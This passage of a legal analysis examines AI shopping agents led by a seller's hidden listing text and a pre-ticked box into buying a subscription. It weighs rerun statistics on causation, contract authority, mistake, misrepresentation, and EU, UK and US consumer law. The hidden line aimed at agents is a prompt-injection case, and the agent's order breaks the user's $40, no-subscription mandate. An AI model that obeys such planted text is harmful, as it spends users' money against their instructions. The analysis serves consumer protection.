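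(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n].

Removing both features lowers the rate by 68 percentage points (interval 54 to 82). The formula for this interval is rough when a rate is as low as 4%, but a more exact method gives 51 to 79, which leads to the same conclusion. Removing only the hidden line lowers the rate by 30 points (interval 12 to 48). The line very probably had some effect, because that interval excludes zero.

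The user is asking about a purchase that did happen, so the relevant figure is the share of plan purchases on the original page that would not have happened without the design, rather than the difference between rates. For both features together, that share is (72 − 4)/72, or 94%. For the hidden line alone, it is (72 − 42)/72, or 42%.

### From a share to a probability

Civil courts in the United States and Britain generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. Many courts in continental Europe expect a firmer conviction. The two features together easily meet the 50% standard at 94%, and even the low end of the confidence interval for that share is 78%. The hidden line alone does not meet it. For every 72 purchases of the plan on the original page, the tester would expect 42 on a page without the line. Most of the purchases therefore don't depend on the line,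 so even if it has a real effect, it probably made no difference to a particular order.

Fifty runs are too few to be sure even of that. The interval for the 42% share extends from about 16% to 60%, so the true share could be on either side of the 50% threshold. If the rates stayed the same, the tester would need about 290 runs of each version to bring the upper end below 50%. Sellers and users should agree on the number of runs in advance, since either could otherwise stop testing when the result suited them.

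The share equals the probability of causation only if two assumptions hold. First, the reruns must reproduce the conditions of the original purchase, so that the disputed order is like a random draw from the runs on the original page. Second, the design must never prevent a purchase that would otherwise have happened. To see why the second matters, suppose each of 100 shopping attempts has a definite outcome on either version of the page. The agent buys the plan in 72 attempts with the hidden line and in 42 without it. If the line never deters an agent, all 42 are among the 72, and the line accounts for the other 30, which is 42% of the 72 purchases.

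But an agent might distrust a listing with a strange invisible claim and buy elsewhere. In the most extreme case, adding the line would prevent 28 of the 42 purchases that agents made without it. Only 14 of the 72 purchases made with the line would then have happened anyway, and the line would account for the other 58, or 81%. Without the second assumption, the test results therefore fit any probability from 42% to 81% that the line caused the purchase. For both features together, 94% is the minimum, so relaxing the assumption can only strengthen the user's case. The rerun logs may show whether agents on the original page ever left the page because they were suspicious.

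Evidence about the individual order can also change the figure, because the 42% is an average over all plan purchases on the original page. If the agent's reasoning in the disputed log repeats the false claim about the fit, the line probably mattered much more often in orders of that kind than on average. If the log shows that the agent worked only from screenshots, the agent never received the line, and the probability is zero regardless of the rerun results.

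The box needs a separate calculation. Subtracting the last two rows of the table gives (42 − 4)/72, or 53%, but that is the effect of the box on a page without the hidden line. To measure its effect on the real page, the tester needs a fourth version with the hidden line and an unticked box. If the agent took the plan in 10 of 50 runs there (20%), the share due to the box would be (72 − 20)/72, or 72%. This and the 42% for the line add up to more than 100% because in some runs removing either feature would have prevented the purchase.

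If the seller created both features and both are unlawful, the 94% doesn't need to be divided between them. The separate figures matter if only the hidden line is unlawful, or if the box came from a template the marketplace supplied.

### When a rerun is no longer possible

Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so a rerun may have to use a newer model than the one that made the purchase. In the steered general shop, with low reasoning, GPT-5.5 bought the best product in 12% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52%, although their dated versions are only eleven weeks apart, about as long as the filter user took to notice the charges. If the newer model resists better, a rerun will understate the page's effect on the old one, so a result near zero on every version of the page shouldn't clear the seller. Models with public weights avoid this problem, because anyone who saves a copy can run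 it later.

The page may have changed too, and an archived copy may not work as a shop. Ersoy and colleagues found that copies of large sites often lose functions such as logging in, searching and filtering. A tester can rebuild just the listing and the checkout, which is enough to test the box and the hidden line. The rebuilt version won't show how the agent chose that listing over others, so it can't support a complaint about search ranking.

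Missing logs are the most serious problem, because without them nobody may know how the agent read the page or whether it saw the line. A court may be able to draw an inference against a company that had the records and failed to keep them, but that doesn't help if the developer never made any. Other customers' orders can then provide indirect evidence. If the marketplace knows which orders came from agents, it can compare how often those orders included the plan before and after the line appeared in the listing. A sharp rise among agents, with no change among human buyers, would suggest that the line was responsible. This comparison is weaker evidence than a rerun, since the mix of models and users may have changed in the same weeks, but it uses real purchases and doesn't require anyone to have saved the original model.

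## Deciding whether the user is bound by the order

A user who proves that a design caused a purchase still needs a legal reason why the order doesn't bind them. That reason comes mainly from contract law, which is largely state law in the United States and national law in the European Union. The answer may differ for the two items in the filter case, because the user asked for the filter and ruled out the plan.

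### Whether software can conclude a contract

In the United States, an order placed by an AI agent can bind the user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing or reviewed the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's enacted version. According to the Act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a user who sets an agent to work doesn't need to know about each order.

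The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts formed with the help of software, as long as the law attributes the software's action to the person the contract would bind. Section 9 of the Uniform Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment counts acts performed through software as the person's own. One of its examples is a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level.

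A shopping agent is less predictable than that computer, and the user neither wrote it nor runs it. The comment to the Uniform Act leaves courts free to adapt the definition if software learns to act autonomously. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, also covers software that someone else operates. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, is a template for national legislation, designed mainly for business contracts. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists relevant factors, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the filter case, the developer runs the agent and earns a commission, but the user deployed it, set the limits and receives the goods. The order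 is therefore the user's act, at least as a starting point.

English courts have reached a similar result without a statute. In 2007, the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically before the insurers knew about them, in a case discussed in *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). EU law has required member states to allow electronic contracts since 2000, but it has no specific rule on contracts made by agents. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, law professor Busch (2026) counts this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law.

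### An order beyond the mandate

The order may be the user's act, but the user had set a $40 limit and forbidden subscriptions. Whether those limits affect the seller depends on how a court classifies the software.

The Uniform Act treats software as a tool, and a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. Under this approach, the mandate is a private setting, and a seller can hold the user to the whole $63 and to the later charges. This is convenient for honest sellers, who can fill any order that arrives, but it makes the mandate useless in a dispute with a seller, however clearly the user wrote it.

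The alternative is to borrow the rules on legal agents. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person they act for, has told them to do. The agent has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct gave the seller reason to believe the agent was allowed to act. In US law this can only be an analogy, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary that courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The comparison is still natural, because a consumer could already ask an assistant or a relative to buy something online with the consumer's credit card, as the law firm CMS's guide *AI shopping agents* points out.

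The agent had actual authority to buy the filter but not to take the plan. Apparent authority is less clear. The user gave the agent a means of payment, and a payment token for $63 may look to the seller like permission to spend $63. But under the protocol that Stripe describes, the agent creates the token after seeing the total. Legal agents can't enlarge their authority just by claiming more, so a token whose amount came from the agent should be weak evidence of apparent authority. A seller that planted a false line to sell the plan would also struggle to show that it reasonably believed the user wanted the plan. If the seller had received the mandate with the order, it could hardly claim apparent authority.

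Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which is optional even for states that adopt the rest, offers a compromise. A seller can't rely on the agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants, also only a proposal, were written for consumer purchases. Their Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when an assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). If a court can separate the filter from the plan, the approaches give these results:

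| Approach | Filter at $34 | Plan at $29 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Binds the user | Binds the user |
| Authority, by analogy | Binds the user | Doesn't bind, unless the user's conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent could take it |
| UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 | Binds the user | The seller can't rely on it if the user couldn't have expected it and the seller knew or should have known |
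| European Law Institute's Article 22 | Binds the user | Probably doesn't bind |

If the court instead treats the order as a single purchase for $63, the whole order exceeded the limit, and the user could be released from the filter as well as the plan under every approach except the first. The listing supports treating them as separate purchases, because it priced the plan separately and let buyers untick it.

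A seller could argue that users should expect agents to exceed their instructions, since only 57% of the shopping trips in Visa's test ended well. Accepting that argument would let manipulative sellers benefit from the unreliability they exploit. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft of contract terms for businesses, includes a stricter definition as one of three options. It treats any departure from the parameters or objectives the user set as unexpected. A $63 order against a $40 limit would therefore count as unexpected without any debate about what was reasonable.

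At the European Law Institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the institute's rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her objection is strong for a seller that shipped goods in good faith, but much weaker for one that caused the unpredictable behaviour. Article 8 distinguishes between these sellers by what they knew, which makes it the most balanced of the four approaches. A US court today would more likely start by treating the agent as a tool, but under section 9 of the Uniform Act it could still consider the surrounding circumstances when deciding the order's effect.

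The user could also become bound after discovering the plan. Under agency law, a principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase and keeps its benefits may ratify it, which makes it binding. The payments on days 30 and 60 shouldn't count as ratification, because the user hadn't noticed them, but continuing to accept filters under the plan after day 75 might.

### When the error was the agent's

If the order binds the user at first, they may still be able to undo it. Section 10 of the Uniform Act looks promising because it lets an individual undo an order that resulted from their error in dealing with another party's software, if that software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. For example, a shopper might type 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation step. On learning of the error, the shopper must promptly report it and return the goods, and must not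 have used them. The parties can't exclude this right by agreement.

But the filter user's software, not the user, made the error in dealing with the seller's website. The official comment limits the provision to human error and classes an error by software as a system error. This rules out the argument that if the law treats the agent's clicks as the user's, it should treat the agent's errors the same way. The user is therefore responsible for the order and can't use the provision to get out of it, although someone who had made a similar error by hand could.

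The condition about correcting errors also works poorly for agents. A seller can meet it with a confirmation screen, which works because a person may notice a wrong quantity or price. An agent that believed the false claim about the fit could see the $63 total and still conclude that the order was right, so the chance to correct it would not help the user.

Section 10 leaves such cases to the ordinary law of mistake. Under the American *Restatement of Contracts*, a contract is voidable, meaning the mistaken party can cancel it, if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially affected the exchange to that party's disadvantage, and was not a risk that party bore. In addition, either the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In the filter case, the seller will argue that anyone who lets software buy without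 review accepts the risk of errors. That argument is plausible when the error is the agent's own, but much less so when the seller lied to the agent.

English law is stricter, and *Quoine v B2C2* shows why. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange automatically closed some customers' positions. It then bought Ether for them from the trading firm B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price for times when the exchange had almost no other orders. Quoine reversed the trades, and a four-judge majority held it liable for doing so (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

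The majority held that a mistake voids a contract at common law only if it concerns a term and the other party actually knew about it. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term. The majority took this distinction from an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. A buyer's wrong belief about the goods normally doesn't void the contract, even if the seller knows about it. The false line in the filter case also concerns a fact about the goods. If the listing stated the plan's price and frequency correctly, the agent made no mistake about the terms, and the user probably can't rely on this doctrine in Britain.

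Because nobody was watching the trades, the majority also had to decide whose knowledge counted. It looked at what the programmer of the party that benefited had known from the time of programming until the contract. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and had set out to exploit this. For a filter seller, the equivalent of the programmer is whoever wrote the hidden line. That person may have intended to mislead agents, but it would be hard to show that only a mistaken buyer would accept the plan. Some buyers might want it anyway, and in the invented rerun the agent took it in 2 of 50 runs even without either manipulative feature.

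The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be undone, because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would help a user whose agent paid an absurd price. It would help less in the filter case, because $29 a month for a filter plan isn't obviously an error.

*Quoine* involved deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the judges could trace a trade back to the programmer's choices. That is harder with an AI shopping agent, because neither its developers nor the user formed any belief about this filter. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the law of mistake for systems of this kind. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to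 judges.

### A false statement that only software read

Misrepresentation suits the filter case better than mistake, because it concerns what the seller said. A contract is generally voidable if one party induced the other to enter it by a false statement of fact, even if the statement wasn't about a term. Even in the oats case, one judge made an exception for a seller guilty of fraud or deceit.

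The difficulty is that no human read or believed the statement. The seller can argue that inducement means influencing a person's mind, and that the law attributes only an agent's actions to the user, not beliefs the agent doesn't have. The user's best reply is that if the agent's click was the user's acceptance, then the statement that produced the click was made to the user. When a seller lies to a human agent, the principal can normally cancel the contract despite never having heard the lie.

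Criminal law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland has already dealt with a version of this problem. It was long unclear whether a machine could be deceived, so the Fraud Act 2006 provides that a person can make a false representation to a system that responds without human involvement. The Act doesn't govern contracts, but it makes it harder to argue that a lie has no legal significance until a person reads it. A civil court should probably accept the user's reply.

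The user must also prove inducement, which can require less than the causation test in the previous section. Under the *Restatement of Contracts*, the false statement need only have contributed substantially to the decision. Judging by the invented rerun, the hidden line probably didn't decide this order, but it raised the rate at which the agent took the plan from 42% to 72%. A court could well regard that as a substantial contribution.

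Whether the user is bound depends partly on who wrote the line. In *Quoine*, the majority gave the example of someone who accepts an offer because a third party lied to them. The contract stands if the person who made the offer neither knew about the lie nor took part in it. So a filter seller could hold the user to the contract if a competitor, or a fault in the marketplace's software, had put the line there without the seller's knowledge. If the seller wrote it, the user can cancel the plan. Cancelling the filter purchase as well would be harder to justify, because the user wanted the filter and the line's only false claim about it concerned the plan.

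### Statutory exits

EU and British consumer law gives users ways out of a purchase that don't require proof of mistake or deceit. The United States has no general right to withdraw from an online purchase, so an American user depends more on contract law, the seller's return policy and rules about the seller's conduct. Recovering the money through a bank or card network is a separate process.

Under Article 8(2) of the EU Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer placing an order must explicitly acknowledge that it creates an obligation to pay. A button used for this must be labelled with unambiguous words to that effect, such as "order with obligation to pay". Otherwise the order doesn't bind the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022) that only the words on the button count, so an explanation elsewhere on the page doesn't make up for a vague label. British regulations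 from 2013 contain a similar rule.

If the button on the filter page was marked only "continue", the user could get out of buying both the filter and the plan, whoever clicked it. If the button was labelled correctly, the outcome depends on whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay on the user's behalf, which Busch considers unsettled. Requiring a human click would make every autonomous purchase unenforceable against the consumer, including the many that followed the user's instructions. But accepting any click by an agent would defeat the rule's purpose of ensuring that people know what they are agreeing to pay.

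A court could take a middle position and treat the mandate as the acknowledgement. The filter user knew they would pay up to $40 for a filter but never acknowledged a monthly payment, so the filter order would stand and the plan would not. However, a seller usually can't see the mandate and so can't tell which orders would stand. This reading also stretches the text, since the consumer is supposed to give the acknowledgement when placing the order.

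A direct data connection has no button, and Busch concludes that sellers can't comply with rules designed for graphical pages. That conclusion may be too strong for the order button rule, because the directive also covers "a similar function", and a court could apply that phrase to the command that completes the checkout. Even then, the user would see a clear label on that command only if the agent passed it on.

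Article 22 of the same directive, which covers pre-ticked extras, is simpler and probably gives the filter user the best result. A trader needs the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main purchase. If the trader inferred consent from a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer can get the payment back. Britain's 2013 regulations give the pre-ticked box as an example of such a default.

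This rule depends on how the seller presented the extra, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent overlooked the box. The user doesn't have to prove that the hidden line had any effect, or even that the agent read it. They would recover the $87 paid for the plan and keep the $34 filter, which is close to what they asked for. A basket that a seller's system returns with an unrequested item should get the same treatment, because the agent has to remove the item to avoid paying for it.

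The seller could argue that the plan was a separate contract, not an extra payment on the filter. It would then have to show that the user accepted that contract, and a box that the seller ticked itself is poor evidence of acceptance. The seller could also argue that the agent consented expressly, for example by opening a page about the plan and pressing a button to confirm it. In that case, the user's argument under Article 22 would be much weaker, and the user would have to rely on authority or misrepresentation. The log of the agent's actions should show whether the agent confirmed the plan or only left the box ticked.

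**The right of withdrawal.** EU and British consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery, or when the first item arrives if the order is for regular deliveries over a set period. CMS expects returns to reduce the practical risk of unwanted purchases by agents in most cases, but that assumes the user notices in time. If the filter arrived on day 3, the user could withdraw from that purchase until day 17, but they didn't notice the plan until day 75.

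If the seller failed to inform the user about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period lasts up to 12 months longer. The user could then still withdraw from both the filter purchase and the plan on day 75. They would have to return the goods, and the seller would refund the payments. The seller couldn't deduct anything for wear, because it had not given the required information.

The seller might, however, have given the information only to the agent. CMS suggests that it might be acceptable for a personal agent to receive the information sellers must by law give consumers, even if the consumer doesn't see all of it before the purchase. If a court accepted this, the filter user would have lost the right to withdraw around day 17 because of a notice that only the agent received. The better view is that the extension should apply unless the notice also reached the user in a form they could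 keep, such as an email to their own address. Users can't exercise a 14-day right they don't know about, and sellers can send that email at almost no cost.

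## Judging the seller under United States consumer law

The filter user may not be able to get out of the plan under American contract law, so it matters more whether the seller broke consumer protection law. Two federal statutes apply. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) regulates recurring charges for online purchases. Consumers can't sue under either one, so a user who wants to sue needs state law.

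### Deception when no person read the claim

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. "Material" means likely to affect what a person buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or show that the design changed any particular order. Test runs on the filter page could therefore help the FTC even if nobody kept logs of the user's purchase.

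The pre-ticked box is a practice, and a charge of $29 a month is material. The parties would dispute whether the box is likely to mislead, since it is visible and makes no false claim. In 2024, the judge in the FTC's lawsuit over Amazon Prime subscriptions accepted that a reasonable shopper could miss small print and think a sign-up button was the only way to check out (Ballard Spahr, 2024). He was deciding only whether the FTC's allegations could go forward, not whether they were true. The FTC could make a similar argument about the box, because human visitors also see it and, as Cuvin and colleagues found, often fall for such designs. The deception claim would be weak, though, if the filter listing gave the plan's price in large type beside the box.

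The hidden line is false, and it is material because it states that the filter is useless without the plan. But under its policy statement on deception, the FTC judges a claim by its effect on consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and no consumer read this line.

The seller can argue that it addressed no consumer. As it would against a misrepresentation claim, the seller would say that the user never held a false belief about the filter, and that the agent is not a consumer. On this view, a court that applied the test to software would be making new law, which is a job for Congress.

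The FTC can reply that the agent is only the channel through which the seller reached the user. Section 5 prohibits "deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and doesn't require a consumer to have read anything. The reasonable-consumer test comes from FTC policy and court decisions. The FTC has also long been able to act against manufacturers that give retailers false claims to pass on to shoppers. When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Here, that group would be people who shop through agents.

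The channel argument works best when the agent repeats the seller's claim to the user, for example that the filter requires a plan. The user then believes something false that came from the seller. In the filter case, the agent may have placed the order without telling the user anything. The FTC would then have to argue that the user was still misled about the purchase, because they thought the agent had ordered only a filter. The seller would blame that belief on the agent's silence.

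The FTC's argument is still the better one for a false claim. Otherwise the same lie, written to get the same person's money, would be illegal in visible text but legal in invisible text. The argument does not make a seller liable when an agent misreads an honest listing and places the wrong order, because the seller has made no misleading claim. A planted command also makes no claim, so the FTC would do better to treat it as unfair rather than deceptive.

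### Unfairness

Under section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unfairness doesn't require anyone to have believed anything, so it is a more secure basis than deception for a case about text that only software reads.

**Substantial injury.** The user lost only $87 on the plan, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people, and 10,000 such losses would total $870,000. The injury must also be real. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, argued in 2024 that the agency had overreached by penalising the maker of an AI writing tool because others could use it to write fake reviews. Ferguson said that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable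 injury, and the FTC later cancelled its order against the company. The filter case is less open to that objection because the seller used the design itself and took real money. A listing with a hidden line that had never affected an order would be a harder case for the FTC.

**Reasonable avoidability.** Delegating a purchase to an agent makes some harms easier to avoid and others harder. An agent can read every line of a page without tiring, and its user can set a spending limit or require it to ask before ordering. The seller will argue that a user who declined these protections could have avoided the loss, and can add that people know agents make mistakes.

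But the user in the filter case did take precautions by setting a $40 limit and ruling out subscriptions. Courts generally ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a way to prevent it. Knowing that agents sometimes choose badly doesn't give a user reason to expect a false statement written for the agent. The user also couldn't have found the hidden line by looking at the listing, and so could not reasonably have avoided the harm it caused.

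The box is a closer case because a user who had looked at the listing could have unticked it. But having to look would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, so the better view is that giving clear instructions was reasonable care. Earlier cases support the idea that a charge can be unfair to a person who never touched the screen. In 2016, a federal court held Amazon liable for billing parents for purchases that children had made inside apps without permission. In 2022, Epic Games settled an FTC case over a design in its game Fortnite that led players, many of them children, to buy things by pressing a single button, as Dickinson recounts. The comparison is imperfect because those parents had not asked their children to buy anything.

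What the user learned afterwards also matters. If the seller emailed a clear receipt on day 1, the user could probably have cancelled before paying the $58 charged on days 30 and 60. The first $29 would still count as unavoidable. If the receipt went only to the agent, the seller would have a much weaker argument that the user could have avoided the later charges.

**Countervailing benefits.** Ticking the box in advance saves buyers who want regular filters only one click, since they could tick it themselves and still avoid having to reorder. A false compatibility claim benefits only the seller. This element does protect accurate text written for machines.

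Together, the elements favour the FTC on the hidden line, even if a court rejects its deception argument. The case against the box alone is less certain under section 5 but much stronger under ROSCA.

### Recurring charges and the agent's click

ROSCA applies to online sales with a "negative option", which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any term that treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The filter plan has two such terms, because the seller treats the failure to untick the box as agreement to the plan and the failure to cancel as agreement to each further month.

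Amazon argued that ROSCA did not apply because Prime members accept only once, when they click to join, and later payments carry out that agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025) rejected this argument. Because members could cancel at any time, the court treated each renewal as if it were a separate contract that the member accepted by staying silent. A filter seller would have the same difficulty arguing that one click by an agent takes the later charges outside ROSCA.

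Anyone who charges a consumer through a negative option must meet three requirements:

1. Clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms in text before obtaining the consumer's billing information.
2. Obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging them.
3. Provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

**Disclosure.** The court took "conspicuous" to mean readily noticeable to the consumer. If the filter page shows the plan's terms prominently, the seller can argue that it met its disclosure duty, since ROSCA doesn't require the consumer to read them. Over a direct data connection, the consumer may not see the terms unless the agent displays them, so a seller that sends terms only to agents relies on someone else's software to meet its legal duty.

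A seller must also disclose a subscription's terms before collecting card details. Amazon broke the law by collecting the details on one page and disclosing Prime's terms on the next. Using stored details doesn't avoid this requirement, although the court had said in 2024 that a company may let customers fill in a saved card after the disclosures. A marketplace that already holds the filter user's card should therefore offer that choice after showing the plan's terms. The checkout Stripe describes has a better sequence, but a $63 total doesn't show that $29 of it will recur, so the basket data would have to include that too.

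Amazon argued that customers gave express informed consent by clicking a button, according to *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024). The court asked whether a reasonable consumer would know that pressing the button meant joining Prime and accepting its material terms, rather than treating the click as conclusive. Because this test depends on what the consumer knows, it creates a problem for any seller that relies on an agent's click. Contract law may attribute the click to the user, but that doesn't mean the user knew what the click meant.

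An agent's click alone should not count as the consumer's express informed consent, but the user's mandate to the agent can supply that consent. A user who tells an agent to subscribe to filters for up to $30 a month has expressly agreed to recurring charges and knows roughly what they will cost. Asking only for a filter is not express agreement to a subscription. The filter user refused any subscription, so the agent had no consent to pass on.

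ROSCA requires whoever makes the charge to obtain consent. The seller has this duty even if it never saw the mandate, although that makes its position more sympathetic. It could ask for the relevant part of the mandate with the order, or ask the user to confirm before the first payment. This would slow autonomous subscriptions a little but would not affect one-off purchases.

If the agent only left the box ticked, nobody clicked to accept the plan, so there was no express consent, even if agents can give it. The hidden line matters if the agent did press a button to accept. If the law attributes both the agent's click and its information to the user, the consent was not informed, because part of that information was a lie about whether the plan was necessary.

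On cancellation, the court defined "simple" as readily understood or performed. Amazon's online process required members to confirm on three pages that they wanted to leave, and the court left a jury to decide whether that was simple. The filter user must be able to stop the payment due on day 90 through a process that isn't much harder than placing the original order.

ROSCA also makes it easier for the FTC to recover money. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has not been able to go straight to court for refunds over an ordinary section 5 violation. It can seek refunds in court for ROSCA violations, as well as civil penalties if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was illegal.

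### The Amazon Prime settlement

The Prime case is the leading recent American case on dark patterns. One Amazon page had a large button for free same-day delivery, which enrolled the shopper in Prime, and a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Shoppers who pressed the button joined even if they never finished buying the product. Amazon's documents described customers who signed up without knowing it, and one document called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer". An AI agent could also enrol a shopper by mistake, and its list of completed orders might not show the enrolment.

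On 25 September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted Prime enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, caps refunds at $51 per person. Some people who had used Prime very little would receive refunds automatically, and others could file claims. Low use is a sensible sign that someone didn't mean to join, but it would work badly for the filter plan, which delivers filters whether or not the user wants them.

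The order requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to show the price and renewal terms on every sign-up page. Amazon must obtain "express, affirmative consent" to the subscription and let members cancel through the same medium they used to join. It also may not falsely represent that customers will be charged for a product unless they subscribe. That prohibition comes close to covering the lie in the filter listing, but it binds only Amazon, applies only to Prime and its successors, and lasts ten years.

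The case settled less law than its size suggests. Eight days before the settlement, the judge ruled that ROSCA covers Prime and that Amazon collected billing information too early. The case settled before a jury could decide the three remaining questions: whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancellation was simple. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from points stated in the order, and said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). Other courts may find the judge's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it, and the case did not address clicks made by AI agents.

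### The FTC's unfinished subscription rule

The FTC tried to add detail to these duties with a "click to cancel" rule in 2024. In July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck it down on procedural grounds. That restored the 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In such a plan, the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. The filter plan falls outside the 1973 rule if the seller ships and charges every month without announcing each shipment first.

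The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a call for comments. It published no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed at all (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). After comments closed on 13 April, the agency could propose a new rule, amend the old one or do nothing (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). By early December 2026, it appeared to have proposed nothing further. ROSCA still applies, and some local governments have adopted their own rules. New York City, for example, adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, *click to cancel*, 2026).

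### State definitions and who may sue

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Colorado and Connecticut use nearly the same words. In one respect, this definition suits agent purchases better than the federal deception test, because it is based on the effect on the user's choice and doesn't require anyone to have believed a false claim. The filter user chose not to subscribe, and the page defeated that choice.

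The definition covers a "user interface", and a seller could argue that invisible text or data sent to an agent is not one. More importantly, all three states put the definition in privacy laws, where it determines whether consent to the use of personal data is valid. It could help a user whose agent was steered into sharing data, but not one who wants a refund for filters.

For the purchase itself, California's Automatic Renewal Law is more useful. It requires affirmative consent to a renewing plan and treats goods sent without that consent as an unconditional gift, so the filter user could keep any filters that arrived under the plan. Consumers generally can't sue under that law directly, but those who lost money can use a violation to seek restitution under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

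Every state also has a general law against deceptive practices, and most let consumers sue. A consumer's case can be harder to win than the government's. In California, for example, a person who sues over a misrepresentation must normally show they relied on it. Whether someone can rely on a statement through software is unresolved, so a private claim based on the missing consent is safer than one based on the hidden line.

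| Law | Who may sue | Use in the filter case |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | Box and hidden line |
| ROSCA | FTC and state attorneys general | The recurring charges |
| General state consumer laws | State attorneys general and, in most states, consumers | Depends on the state's rules on reliance and loss |
| California Unfair Competition Law, based on the Automatic Renewal Law | State and some local prosecutors, and consumers who lost money | The missing consent to the plan |
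| California privacy law | The attorney general and the state privacy agency | None, unless the page also obtained consent to use personal data |

### What regulators have said about agents

As of early December 2026, no FTC action or reported US court decision appears to address a seller's design aimed at shopping agents. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns access to Amazon's site by an outside company's agent. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* describes the case as pending in the Ninth Circuit.

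The FTC has issued two drafts on related subjects. One, from July 2026, concerns AI companies that steer their own systems in ways consumers would not expect. In it, the FTC suggests that a clear disclosure can reduce a company's liability, but only if it is prominent enough to change what consumers expect, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. By the same reasoning, a seller's notice to an agent should not count until it reaches the user.

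The other draft, from August 2026, concerns prices tailored to individual customers. It could matter if a seller recognises agents and charges their users more. Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that a retailer may deceive customers by not disclosing a personalised price when they reasonably believe that everyone sees the same one. But a higher price for everyone who uses an agent may not count as "personalised" under the draft.

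Ferguson came closer to addressing the question on 25 September 2026, when he rejected the idea that companies can blame their AI agents for the agents' actions. He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He was talking about companies' responsibility for their own agents, but sellers and users could both use the comparison. A seller would argue that the user's tool placed the order. The user could answer that feeding false information to a person's tool deceives the person, and that answer should prevail in the case of the hidden line.

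## Judging the seller under European Union and British consumer law

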